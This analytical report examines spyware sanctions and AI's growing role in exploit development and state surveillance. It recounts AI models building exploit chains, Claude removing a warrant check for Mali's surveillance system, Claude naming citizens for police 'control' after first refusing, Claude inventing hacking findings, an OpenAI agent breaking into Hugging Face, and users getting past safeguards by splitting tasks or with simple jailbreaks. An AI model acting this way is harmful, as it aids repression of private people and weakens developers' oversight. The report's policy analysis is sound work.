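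An unnamed official gave a fuller reason in CyberScoop's *Treasury removes Intellexa spyware-linked trio from sanctions list*. The official said that each of the three had shown "measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa, and that the willingness to lift sanctions was part of what made them effective. That is right in principle, because a person who can never get off the list has no reason to change. But Treasury published no evidence of the separation. Two months later, the Greek court convicted one of the three for earlier conduct, which doesn't contradict the official's account.

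NSO was still on the Entity List in May 2026, but its position in Washington had improved. In October 2025 it confirmed its sale to American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds. CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* reports that the price was several tens of millions of dollars and that the sale needed approval from Israel's defence ministry. The following month David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, became chairman. According to SC Media, NSO said that its headquarters would stay in Israel and that Israeli authorities would continue to regulate it.

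In May 2026 Michigan Public described the status of the acquisition as unclear. Representative Summer Lee had asked the Commerce Department about the deal and any plans for American agencies to use NSO's products. American ownership doesn't remove a company from the Entity List, but it could help NSO argue that it no longer belongs there.

### What happened to NSO's business

NSO's finances are the best evidence that outside pressure can hurt a vendor. In 2020 it made an operating profit of $99 million. By December 2021 a group of its creditors was calling it insolvent. In 2022 it cut about 100 of its 750 jobs, and the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks to buy its technology after the White House condemned the idea.

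The blacklisting can't explain all of NSO's financial trouble, which had started earlier. When new managers took over the fund that owned NSO in the summer of 2021, the company had gone months without a new sale and was in danger of missing its November payroll. The Financial Times later reported that its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, had proposed selling to customers it had previously considered too risky, and that the fund's managers refused. Financial pressure can therefore tempt a vendor to lower its standards, which sanctions are meant to raise.

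NSO's value also seems to have fallen, from about $1 billion in 2019 to tens of millions of dollars in 2025. But the two prices can't be compared directly, because lenders had provided about $500 million for the 2019 buyout and the reported terms of the 2025 sale don't make clear who would bear that debt. The pressure weakened NSO but didn't close it, and CTech reports that before the sale the company had recovered from years of losses to roughly break even while still on the blacklist.

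### Where the customers went

Much of the demand may have moved to other companies, like the ones that Safir, the former Moroccan intelligence officer, said approached his agency in 2022. Paragon now earns about as much in a year as NSO did in 2020. It claims to sell only to democracies, so if it has taken NSO's place, controls may have changed which governments get the best tools, even if total spending hasn't fallen. That would help dissidents in Saudi Arabia, unless another vendor supplied the Saudi government instead.

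Candiru is the clearest case of a company that kept operating after it was blacklisted. In 2026, almost five years after the listing, its spyware reached devices at Al Jazeera through online advertisements.

The evidence on Intellexa is more mixed. Recorded Future's researchers found that use of Predator appeared to slow in 2025, as it would if sanctions were working. They still saw it in Iraq and probably Pakistan, and in Mozambique until at least late June. They also warned that Intellexa had changed how it named its web domains, so part of the apparent decline may be because Predator was better hidden, The Record reports. Google's patches were disrupting Intellexa's attacks in the same period, and Intellexa's founder was facing trial in Greece. Either could have reduced Predator's use without the Treasury's sanctions.

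Britain's estimate of how many countries have access to spyware has risen since 2023, reaching about 100 in April 2026. At most, the rise shows that controls didn't stop new countries from buying. It doesn't show whether they slowed the trade, because such totals may not fall when customers stop buying.

### The missing comparison

To measure what the controls achieved, researchers would need to know what the trade would have looked like without them. Comparing NSO's accounts from before and after its blacklisting doesn't help much, because nobody can separate the effect of the blacklisting from the effects of other events around that time. In November 2021, the month the United States blacklisted NSO, an appeals court rejected the company's claim to immunity, Apple sued it, and Israel reportedly shortened its list of permitted buyers. The Pegasus Project had damaged NSO's reputation four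 months earlier.

Comparing NSO with Paragon, a vendor that was not blacklisted, is also misleading, because Paragon was younger and had no public scandal until 2025. If some of NSO's customers moved to Paragon, the comparison would count the same sales twice, as NSO's loss and as Paragon's growth. The blacklist would then look very effective even if governments were buying as much spyware as before.

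The number of active contracts each year, by vendor and country, would be much better evidence. Researchers could then see whether governments that lost access to NSO bought from someone else, how long that took, and whether the replacement worked as well. Israel's defence ministry must have many of these figures, because it licenses the sales, but it doesn't publish them.

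## Can AI replace the experts that governments had to pay for?

Sanctions, lawsuits and export rules would matter much less if AI let governments do without spyware vendors.

AI can now do much of the work that vendors' engineers do, including some that until recently only specialists could do. But no published case shows AI building everything needed to take over a current phone remotely. In the cases that come closest, experts still chose the targets or solved the hardest problems.

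A vendor's work consists of seven jobs: finding flaws, joining exploits into a chain, getting the chain onto a phone, writing the implant, keeping it hidden, running the servers, and making sense of the stolen data.

### Finding flaws

Anthropic's staff gave Claude Mythos Preview very little help when they tested it before its announcement in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for possible vulnerabilities and reported what it found. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports.

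A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in which a number wraps round when it gets too large, as in FORCEDENTRY. It let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network, but not take control of them.

The model's reports were mostly reliable. Professional reviewers checked 198 of them and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

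Much of the software on phones is closed, meaning that its makers don't publish the source code. For closed programs, Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from the finished product and then searched it for flaws. Carlini and colleagues used this method to find flaws in smartphone firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that gave them root privilege. They don't name the phones or say whether an attacker would need to be holding one.

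Attackers have automated the search for flaws too. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, who used Claude to look for flaws around the clock. AI agents examined the software of network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's computers. The agents suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies of the products, revising each exploit until it worked. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

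Two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. They had some training, but much less experience than the former intelligence officers whom spyware vendors hire. The group targeted about 50 organisations and took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The case shows that people early in their careers can run an automated search for zero-days, though the same search might not work on an iPhone, which has different protections from a network appliance.

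In May 2026, Google described a fairly simple zero-day that criminals had developed with AI. A programmer had written an exception into a login check, and the exception trusted something it shouldn't have. Older automated tools mostly look for crashes and would probably miss such a mistake, but Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that AI models are good at noticing when code contradicts its programmer's intentions. The criminals planned to use the flaw in a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the flaw first.

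### Building exploit chains

A spyware vendor has to turn separate flaws into one attack that works reliably. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to build exploits from the flaws it found and combine them into complete attack chains.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost no ability to develop exploits. In one test on the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so each success covered only the first stage of a real attack.

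The model's work on Linux is relevant to the later stages because Android is built on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and gained root privilege with more than half of them. The researchers also have nearly a dozen examples of it combining two, three or four flaws in one attack. In a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting a known flaw, so these tests may overstate what it could do with a new one.

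All of these attacks started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them because the kernel's other defences blocked it. But with no human help after the first request, it found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and built an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of a server. Several protections that would normally have made this harder did not cover the code it attacked.

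By the autumn of 2026, models were building complete exploit chains. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model built five working chains in laboratory tests and that the flaws Anthropic reported now have patches. *Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and 0-Click Linux Exploit Chains* (Baran, 2026) reports that the Chrome chain needed one click and the Linux chain needed none. The zero-click result suggests progress since April, though the April test may not have attacked the same parts of Linux. The model also got past an Android lock screen, which would mainly help police who had already seized the phone.

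Similar work is possible with a model that is already on sale. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software for weaknesses, took six days to chain three Chrome flaws into an attack that could run code on Windows, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW's researchers are professionals, so this is evidence that AI makes experts faster, not that it replaces them.

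Phones without the latest updates are easier to hack because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration exploit for a recently disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A demonstration is not a finished weapon, but a government that could turn patches into exploits this quickly might not need zero-days to hack people whose phones update late, as Samsung phones did in the Variston case.

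### How fast the models are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a hacking task a model can complete by itself, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI estimates this time for each task, using measured times for more than a third of them. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

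In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks almost three times as long and the second almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Separate measurements by METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

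The test's tasks are too short to show how long a task the newest models can complete. Only six take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI has measured human times for only a few of those six, so some of the estimated lengths could be well off.

AISI also tests models on two simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other, in three of ten attempts. But the models started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. AISI plans to add monitoring and live responses to attacks, because undefended networks no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

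These results are good evidence that AI's hacking ability is improving very quickly. They are much weaker evidence about spyware, because none of the tests involved a phone, and a spyware vendor's hardest problem is getting into one.

### The closest AI has come to hacking a phone

In September 2025, Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which uses hardware to stop malicious code from reaching memory that it shouldn't. According to the security company Calif, Apple spent five years building it, and Apple's research found that it disrupts every publicly known exploit chain against recent iPhone software.

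Calif got access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and used it to build an exploit that defeated this protection on a Mac. TechRadar reports that the work took five days. The iPhone 17's chip has the same protection, so the result is relevant to phones. But the exploit started from an ordinary account on the Mac, so it matches only the last stage of a phone attack. Particle News reports that the model helped find the flaws and speed up the work, but the researchers still had to devise the way around Apple's new protection.

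Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a worm, or self-spreading program, that moves from phone to phone through calls on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. In a September 2026 demonstration, Calif used an Android phone to call an iPhone 17e and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing, without the victim having to answer. Calif then used the iPhone to do the same to another Android phone.

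Calif's team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif estimates that a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months. Calif says AI can already do most of the work, while its own people judged what to target and how to test it safely. *Researchers Build WeChat Zero-Click Worm Hijacking Phones via Calls* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team used a combination of AI models.

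WeWorm is the closest published example to an AI-built zero-click attack on current phones, but it does less than Pegasus. The attacker has to be one of the victim's WeChat contacts, or hack one first. The exploit also takes over only the WeChat account, not the phone. Calif writes that an attacker could control the whole device by also exploiting other flaws, which it has reported to manufacturers, but the worm it demonstrated didn't do this.

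Some governments that want to spy on an exiled activist might need access only to the activist's WeChat account, not the rest of the phone. Almost everyone in China uses the app, as do Chinese communities abroad, and an attacker who controls an account can read its messages and write to the owner's friends.

### Running an attack

The Chinese state-sponsored campaign of 2025 shows how little time people may need to spend on an intrusion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one typical sequence in which Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Later, Claude spent two to six hours searching a stolen database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

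Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the skill it supplied. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and approved each major step. The hacking tools were mostly standard ones that anyone can download. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Such mistakes matter little on a company network, where the attacker can try again, but a failed exploit on a phone may leave a crash record for an investigator to find.

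AI has since taken on most of the tasks that support an intrusion. The Russian espionage group that used DarkSword against hotel guests had AI choose and register web domains, set up servers, send deceptive emails and watch for victims who fell for them. Anthropic found that people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. AI also makes language less of an obstacle. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies as they arrived. The operator was trying to recruit informants, but a customer of one-click spyware needs equally convincing messages to get targets to click a link.

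Google's analysts saw a Chinese group use Gemini to speed up work on software that manages relays, which are chains of other people's devices that hide where an attack comes from. Spyware vendors run similar networks to conceal their customers.

There is less evidence on implants. An Iranian surveillance unit used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. PROMPTSPY, the Android program that takes instructions from an AI model, can record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and puts an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing it does nothing. Neither is as capable as the Pegasus implant. But building an implant was never the main obstacle, because a government can get a basic one without AI. The Italian company GR Sistemi made one by repackaging free code.

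The Russian group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malicious programs. When a product detected one, the agents rewrote the program until none did. This works when the attacker can run the same security product as the victim. It would work less well against forensic researchers, who can keep secret which traces they look for. Citizen Lab, for example, withheld the internal name that helped it attribute FORCEDENTRY to NSO.

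Google reported in November 2026 that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks on real targets without human direction (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Spies and criminals are increasingly using such frameworks, in which several AI agents divide the work.

### Making sense of the data

A hacked phone can produce more messages and recordings than an agency's staff can review. Several governments already use AI to do this work. A Chinese intelligence operation that monitors religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but Anthropic reports that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 posts and name 39 opposition accounts.

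These operations mostly used public posts, but the same methods would work on messages from a hacked phone. A customer's spyware licence and the number of people it has to read the results both limit how many phones it can watch at once. AI relaxes only the staffing limit, which may lead customers to buy bigger licences.

A commercial vendor seems to have been adding AI to a surveillance product. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells surveillance tools. The user gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group. The resulting reports, in formal Arabic, looked like government briefings. The user also had Claude write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics.

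An S2T brochure that journalists found in leaked Colombian military files in 2023 suggests how these pieces might work together. It described fake accounts that join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect lists of their members and eventually trick people into letting the customer hack their devices. Anthropic found the project at a pilot stage, with no evidence that anyone had used the later steps on real targets. The case doesn't show AI hacking a phone, but it does show a surveillance company using AI to do more for its customers, which could strengthen its business.

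### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

The clearest case of AI replacing a team of engineers comes from Mali. One person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance system called Lakana 360. The customer was Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

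Anthropic describes a system that collects call records, text messages and phone calls. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, guess when they are meeting secretly and match them against the national biometric register. An officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by AI. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes the dossiers at the consultant's request.

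A few years ago, a government wanting such a system would probably have hired a large contractor, whose managers or home government might have objected, but Mali needed only one consultant with an AI subscription. The finished system runs on the government's own computers, using AI models stored there, so banning the consultant didn't shut it down.

But the consultant didn't have to break into anything, because mobile operators can already see their customers' calls and texts, and a government can order them to share. The hard part was building software to handle all that data. Hacking a phone is a different problem, because Apple and Google are trying to keep the attacker out.

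This difference limits what the Malian system can collect. It flags people who use encryption, but intercepting network traffic doesn't reveal what they write on Signal or WhatsApp. Mali would still need access to a phone to read those messages, and it could use Lakana 360 to choose whose phone to hack. AI-built surveillance could therefore increase demand for commercial spyware.

### What an AI-built chain might cost

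Apple's security team says the exploit chains in such spyware "cost millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Carlini and colleagues published far lower costs for AI.

| What the money bought | Price |
|---|---|
| Intellexa's 2022 offer: ten phones at a time by one-click attack, with a year of replacement exploits | €8 million |
| A thousand AI searches of OpenBSD | Under $20,000 |
| Several hundred AI searches of FFmpeg, a widely used video library | About $10,000 |
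| An AI-written exploit for a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000 |
| A harder one that combined two known Linux flaws | Under $2,000 |

If a phone chain needs four flaws, and each costs $20,000 to find (as much as the whole OpenBSD search) and $2,000 to exploit (as much as the harder Linux exploit), the chain would cost $88,000. That is about 1 percent of Intellexa's price, which was worth roughly $8 million at the time.

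This estimate is almost certainly too low. The OpenBSD search didn't find a way to take over a machine, let alone a phone, and the Linux exploits started from flaws that other people had already found. If a phone were ten times as hard, the chain would cost $880,000. A government would also have to replace it whenever the manufacturer patched one of the flaws. In 2023, Intellexa needed about 45 days to replace a Chrome exploit and then quickly lost the new one, which suggests that a government could need eight chains a year. At $880,000 each, they would cost about $7 million, nearly as much as the contract.

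The factor of ten is invented, so the total isn't a forecast. The saving depends on how much harder phones are to hack than the software in Anthropic's tests, and on how long an AI-built chain would last. Nobody has published either figure.

The AI figures also leave out engineers' salaries, test phones, the implant, servers, training and support, all of which a vendor includes in its price. And they depend on access to a model that Anthropic had restricted. XBOW's Chrome chain, which The Hacker News valued at $250,000, may be a better guide. It took six days, which is very little work for a product worth that much, unless the team was large.

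Vendors can also spread their costs across many customers. NSO had revenue of $243 million and an operating profit of $99 million in 2020, so it spent about $144 million, or $2.4 million for each of the 60 customers it reported in mid-2021. A government that built its own spyware would have to pay for everything itself.

### Who gains most

CSIS expects hackers with moderate skills to gain most from AI, while the British assessment that Koch cites is that only highly capable groups will make full use of frontier AI in the near term. The evidence on phone attacks supports the British view so far. Calif and XBOW are teams of experts, and people still did the most original part of the work on the Mac.

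Some evidence suggests that AI can replace these experts. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic employees with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take control of a program remotely, left it to work overnight, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. But these employees worked at the company that made the model and had colleagues who could check whether the exploit was real. A police force in a country with few engineers would have neither advantage.

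A French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 political and media organisations in Europe and got into at least 14 of them. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, on at least four sites. Anthropic concludes from this and similar cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic also writes that the attacks were of familiar kinds, using stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails. These methods work on poorly protected organisations, but a fully updated iPhone is much harder to get into.

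However, none of the hackers in that report used Mythos or a comparable Claude model. They used weaker models than the ones that built exploit chains in the laboratory, so their results probably understate what similar people could do with the best models of late 2026.

With AI, governments still seem to need experts, but fewer of them. NSO had about 750 employees in 2022, though many of them didn't write exploits. Before AI, a state that could recruit only ten good engineers had little chance of matching NSO, but it may now have a realistic one. A state that can't recruit any will probably keep buying spyware, perhaps from new, very small vendors.

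AI's ability to exploit software flaws could change quickly. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its best public model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Within a month, that judgement no longer held with Mythos Preview. By October, an XBOW team had built a full browser exploit chain with a model that anyone could buy.

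## Can AI developers keep abusive governments from using their models?

AI developers can cut off a government once they have identified it, but they often can't tell that an account belongs to one, and a determined agency can find other ways to get access. Developers can also withhold a powerful model from almost everyone, but that works only until another company releases a comparable one. If that model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it.

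### How the two kinds of control compare

A spyware vendor has few customers and knows them well, while an AI developer may have millions who signed up online. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity after they have started using its models, if it detects signs of abuse such as reselling access or using an account from China, Russia or Iran, where it doesn't offer its services.

| | Spyware vendor | AI developer hosting its own model |
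|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the customer | The agency or reseller that signed the contract | Often just an account, whose details may be false |
| Rules on use | Contract terms and export licence | Usage policy and the model's refusals |
| View of the customer's activity | NSO says it needs permission to read the log | Every request |
| Way of cutting a customer off | Remote shut-off and no more updates | Banning the account |
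| What the customer keeps | Data already collected | Data, and any software the model helped write |

A spyware vendor knows its customer but says it can't see the targets, while an AI developer can see the work but may not know who it is for. In one case, engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police thought they were using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was secretly passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude. The engineers built a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Anthropic learned of it while investigating DeepSeek for copying Claude.

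### Anthropic's account of its own record

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic banned the accounts in each surveillance case, but by then Claude had often done much of the work.

Claude refused most reliably when a request was openly harmful. It refused nine of ten such requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. In the Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants in Syria, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation but drafted the recruitment messages. It refused to profile people or write propaganda for two Iranian security units, but the safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software.

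That last pattern matters most for spyware because much of the code in a surveillance product looks like code that ordinary companies write. A model's refusals are therefore more likely to stop an officer who asks for a dossier on a dissident than an engineer building the database behind it.

In one failure that came close to direct repression, a user linked to China's police asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control", for example by stopping them from filing petitions or watching their movements. In a linked case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

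A ban ends the developer's help but doesn't disable what the user has already built. Mali's surveillance system survived the ban on its builder, and a weapons group in Yemen had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

All of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The company chose the cases, calls them notable rather than typical, and can't count the governments it failed to notice. It learned of some cases only from outsiders. Investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner tipped it off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to one in Kenya. Still, Anthropic admits specific failures in the report and often names the government involved, which NSO does not do in its transparency reports.

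### Governments as open customers

When a government openly signs a contract with an AI developer, the developer has to negotiate limits with a customer that can punish it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Just Security.

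The courts have since split. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

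NSO presents its ability to shut off a customer as a protection against abuse, but the American court treated a similar ability as a danger to the customer. Other governments can reason the same way, which gives them a motive to prefer models they run themselves. A developer with a much better model still has some leverage, though. Just Security reported that several federal agencies were working around the president's order to test Mythos Preview for defence.

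There is little public evidence so far of companies selling AI hacking tools to governments in the way that NSO sells Pegasus. The nearest cases involve surveillance. Anthropic banned an account that apparently belonged to S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean company that seemed to be preparing several brands of a monitoring product for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. Another user Anthropic banned, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, was drafting bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to government offices. In such cases the AI developer sees a company's account and has to work out who the final customer is, much as NSO may see only a reseller's signature.

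### Keeping the strongest models back

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, included $100 million in usage credits. By September, participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) temporarily limited its GLM-5.3 model to selected security partners and delayed the public release of the model's files by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

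Vetted users can get a model that refuses fewer requests. In June OpenAI made its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). How safe this is depends heavily on whether the developer chooses the right users and notices if they change. Spyware vendors have often failed at both, though an AI developer can at least keep monitoring users' requests.

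A few members of a private online chat group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, helped by a member who worked for one of the company's contractors. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they had used it continuously since then, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group seems to have done no harm, but a foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor's employee, and would be less likely than this group to demonstrate its access to journalists.

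Otherwise, the restrictions seem to have held fairly well. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models or with Fable, a less restricted model offered more widely. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but none worked. These findings cover only what Anthropic detected, and a state agency would probably be more careful than these criminals.

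Restrictions also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, wanted Claude's help to investigate after an OpenAI agent broke into it. Claude's safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, as *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts. European governments complained that a private American company was deciding who could prepare for attacks. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, warned in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that many volunteers who maintain widely used free software might get no access.

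### Stolen access and resellers

Companies that build products on a hosted model identify themselves to the developer with an access key, a secret code. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the requests appear to come from the owner. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals broke into a company and used its key for about three weeks to attack other targets.

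Anthropic says that thieves took these keys from its customers, not from its own systems. That affects who is to blame, but it does little to help the developer control access, because the developer can't make every customer protect its keys. Stolen access also reaches people who wouldn't steal it themselves, because thieves sell keys to brokers, who supply unofficial resellers. When a key stops working, the resellers switch to a new one. Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that actually led to a different model, and stole the buyers' Anthropic logins.

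A security service that bought access to a model from criminals would be giving them its requests, which they may record and sell. An agency that wants to keep its targets secret has a good reason to run a model on its own computers instead.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, lets a company acquire some of a rival's abilities without stealing its files. Anthropic reported unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese companies. The largest campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

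Z.ai's campaign is the most relevant to hacking. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers wrote hacking exercises and tried to collect leading American models' answers to them. Anthropic says Fable's cyber safeguards frustrated the researchers, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought were less protected. Strong safeguards on one model therefore did little to stop Z.ai while it could still learn from others.

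Anthropic also found in experiments that a model trained on another model's answers can gain hacking ability even when those answers contain little about hacking, because general reasoning carries over. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its report doesn't establish how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from copying. Axios reports that Z.ai also trained the model by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments.

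### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They give both kinds the same tests, find the earlier closed model whose score the open-weight model matches, and count the time between the two release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses this method. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, eight of which would normally require an expert with at least ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a later comparison by Epoch AI, a research organisation, using its own index of hacking ability.

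| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |

AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that open-weight models were catching up. Barry's newer figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI used a different measure.

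The gap also depends on the task. In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent for its progress towards working exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best American models reached for about 20 of the flaws. An exploit that doesn't reach that stage is of little use to a spyware vendor. On the simulated network attack, however, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

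GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. Fasano and colleagues judge that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete exploits without human help. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the spring, IAPS had estimated that Chinese models could reach Mythos's level "by November 2026 or sooner".

Barry's estimate suggests a longer wait. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was the start of 2026, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. The two findings can both be true if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often. Fasano and colleagues also work for a competitor, though Epoch AI's researchers found independent evidence of GLM-5.3's skill. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing, turned fixes that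 Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users into attacks that could read files on a visitor's computer. Those attacks are far short of taking over a phone, but GLM-5.3 needed no expert to write them.

Safeguards on these models offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. A user who has a model's files can also retrain it to remove even strong refusals.

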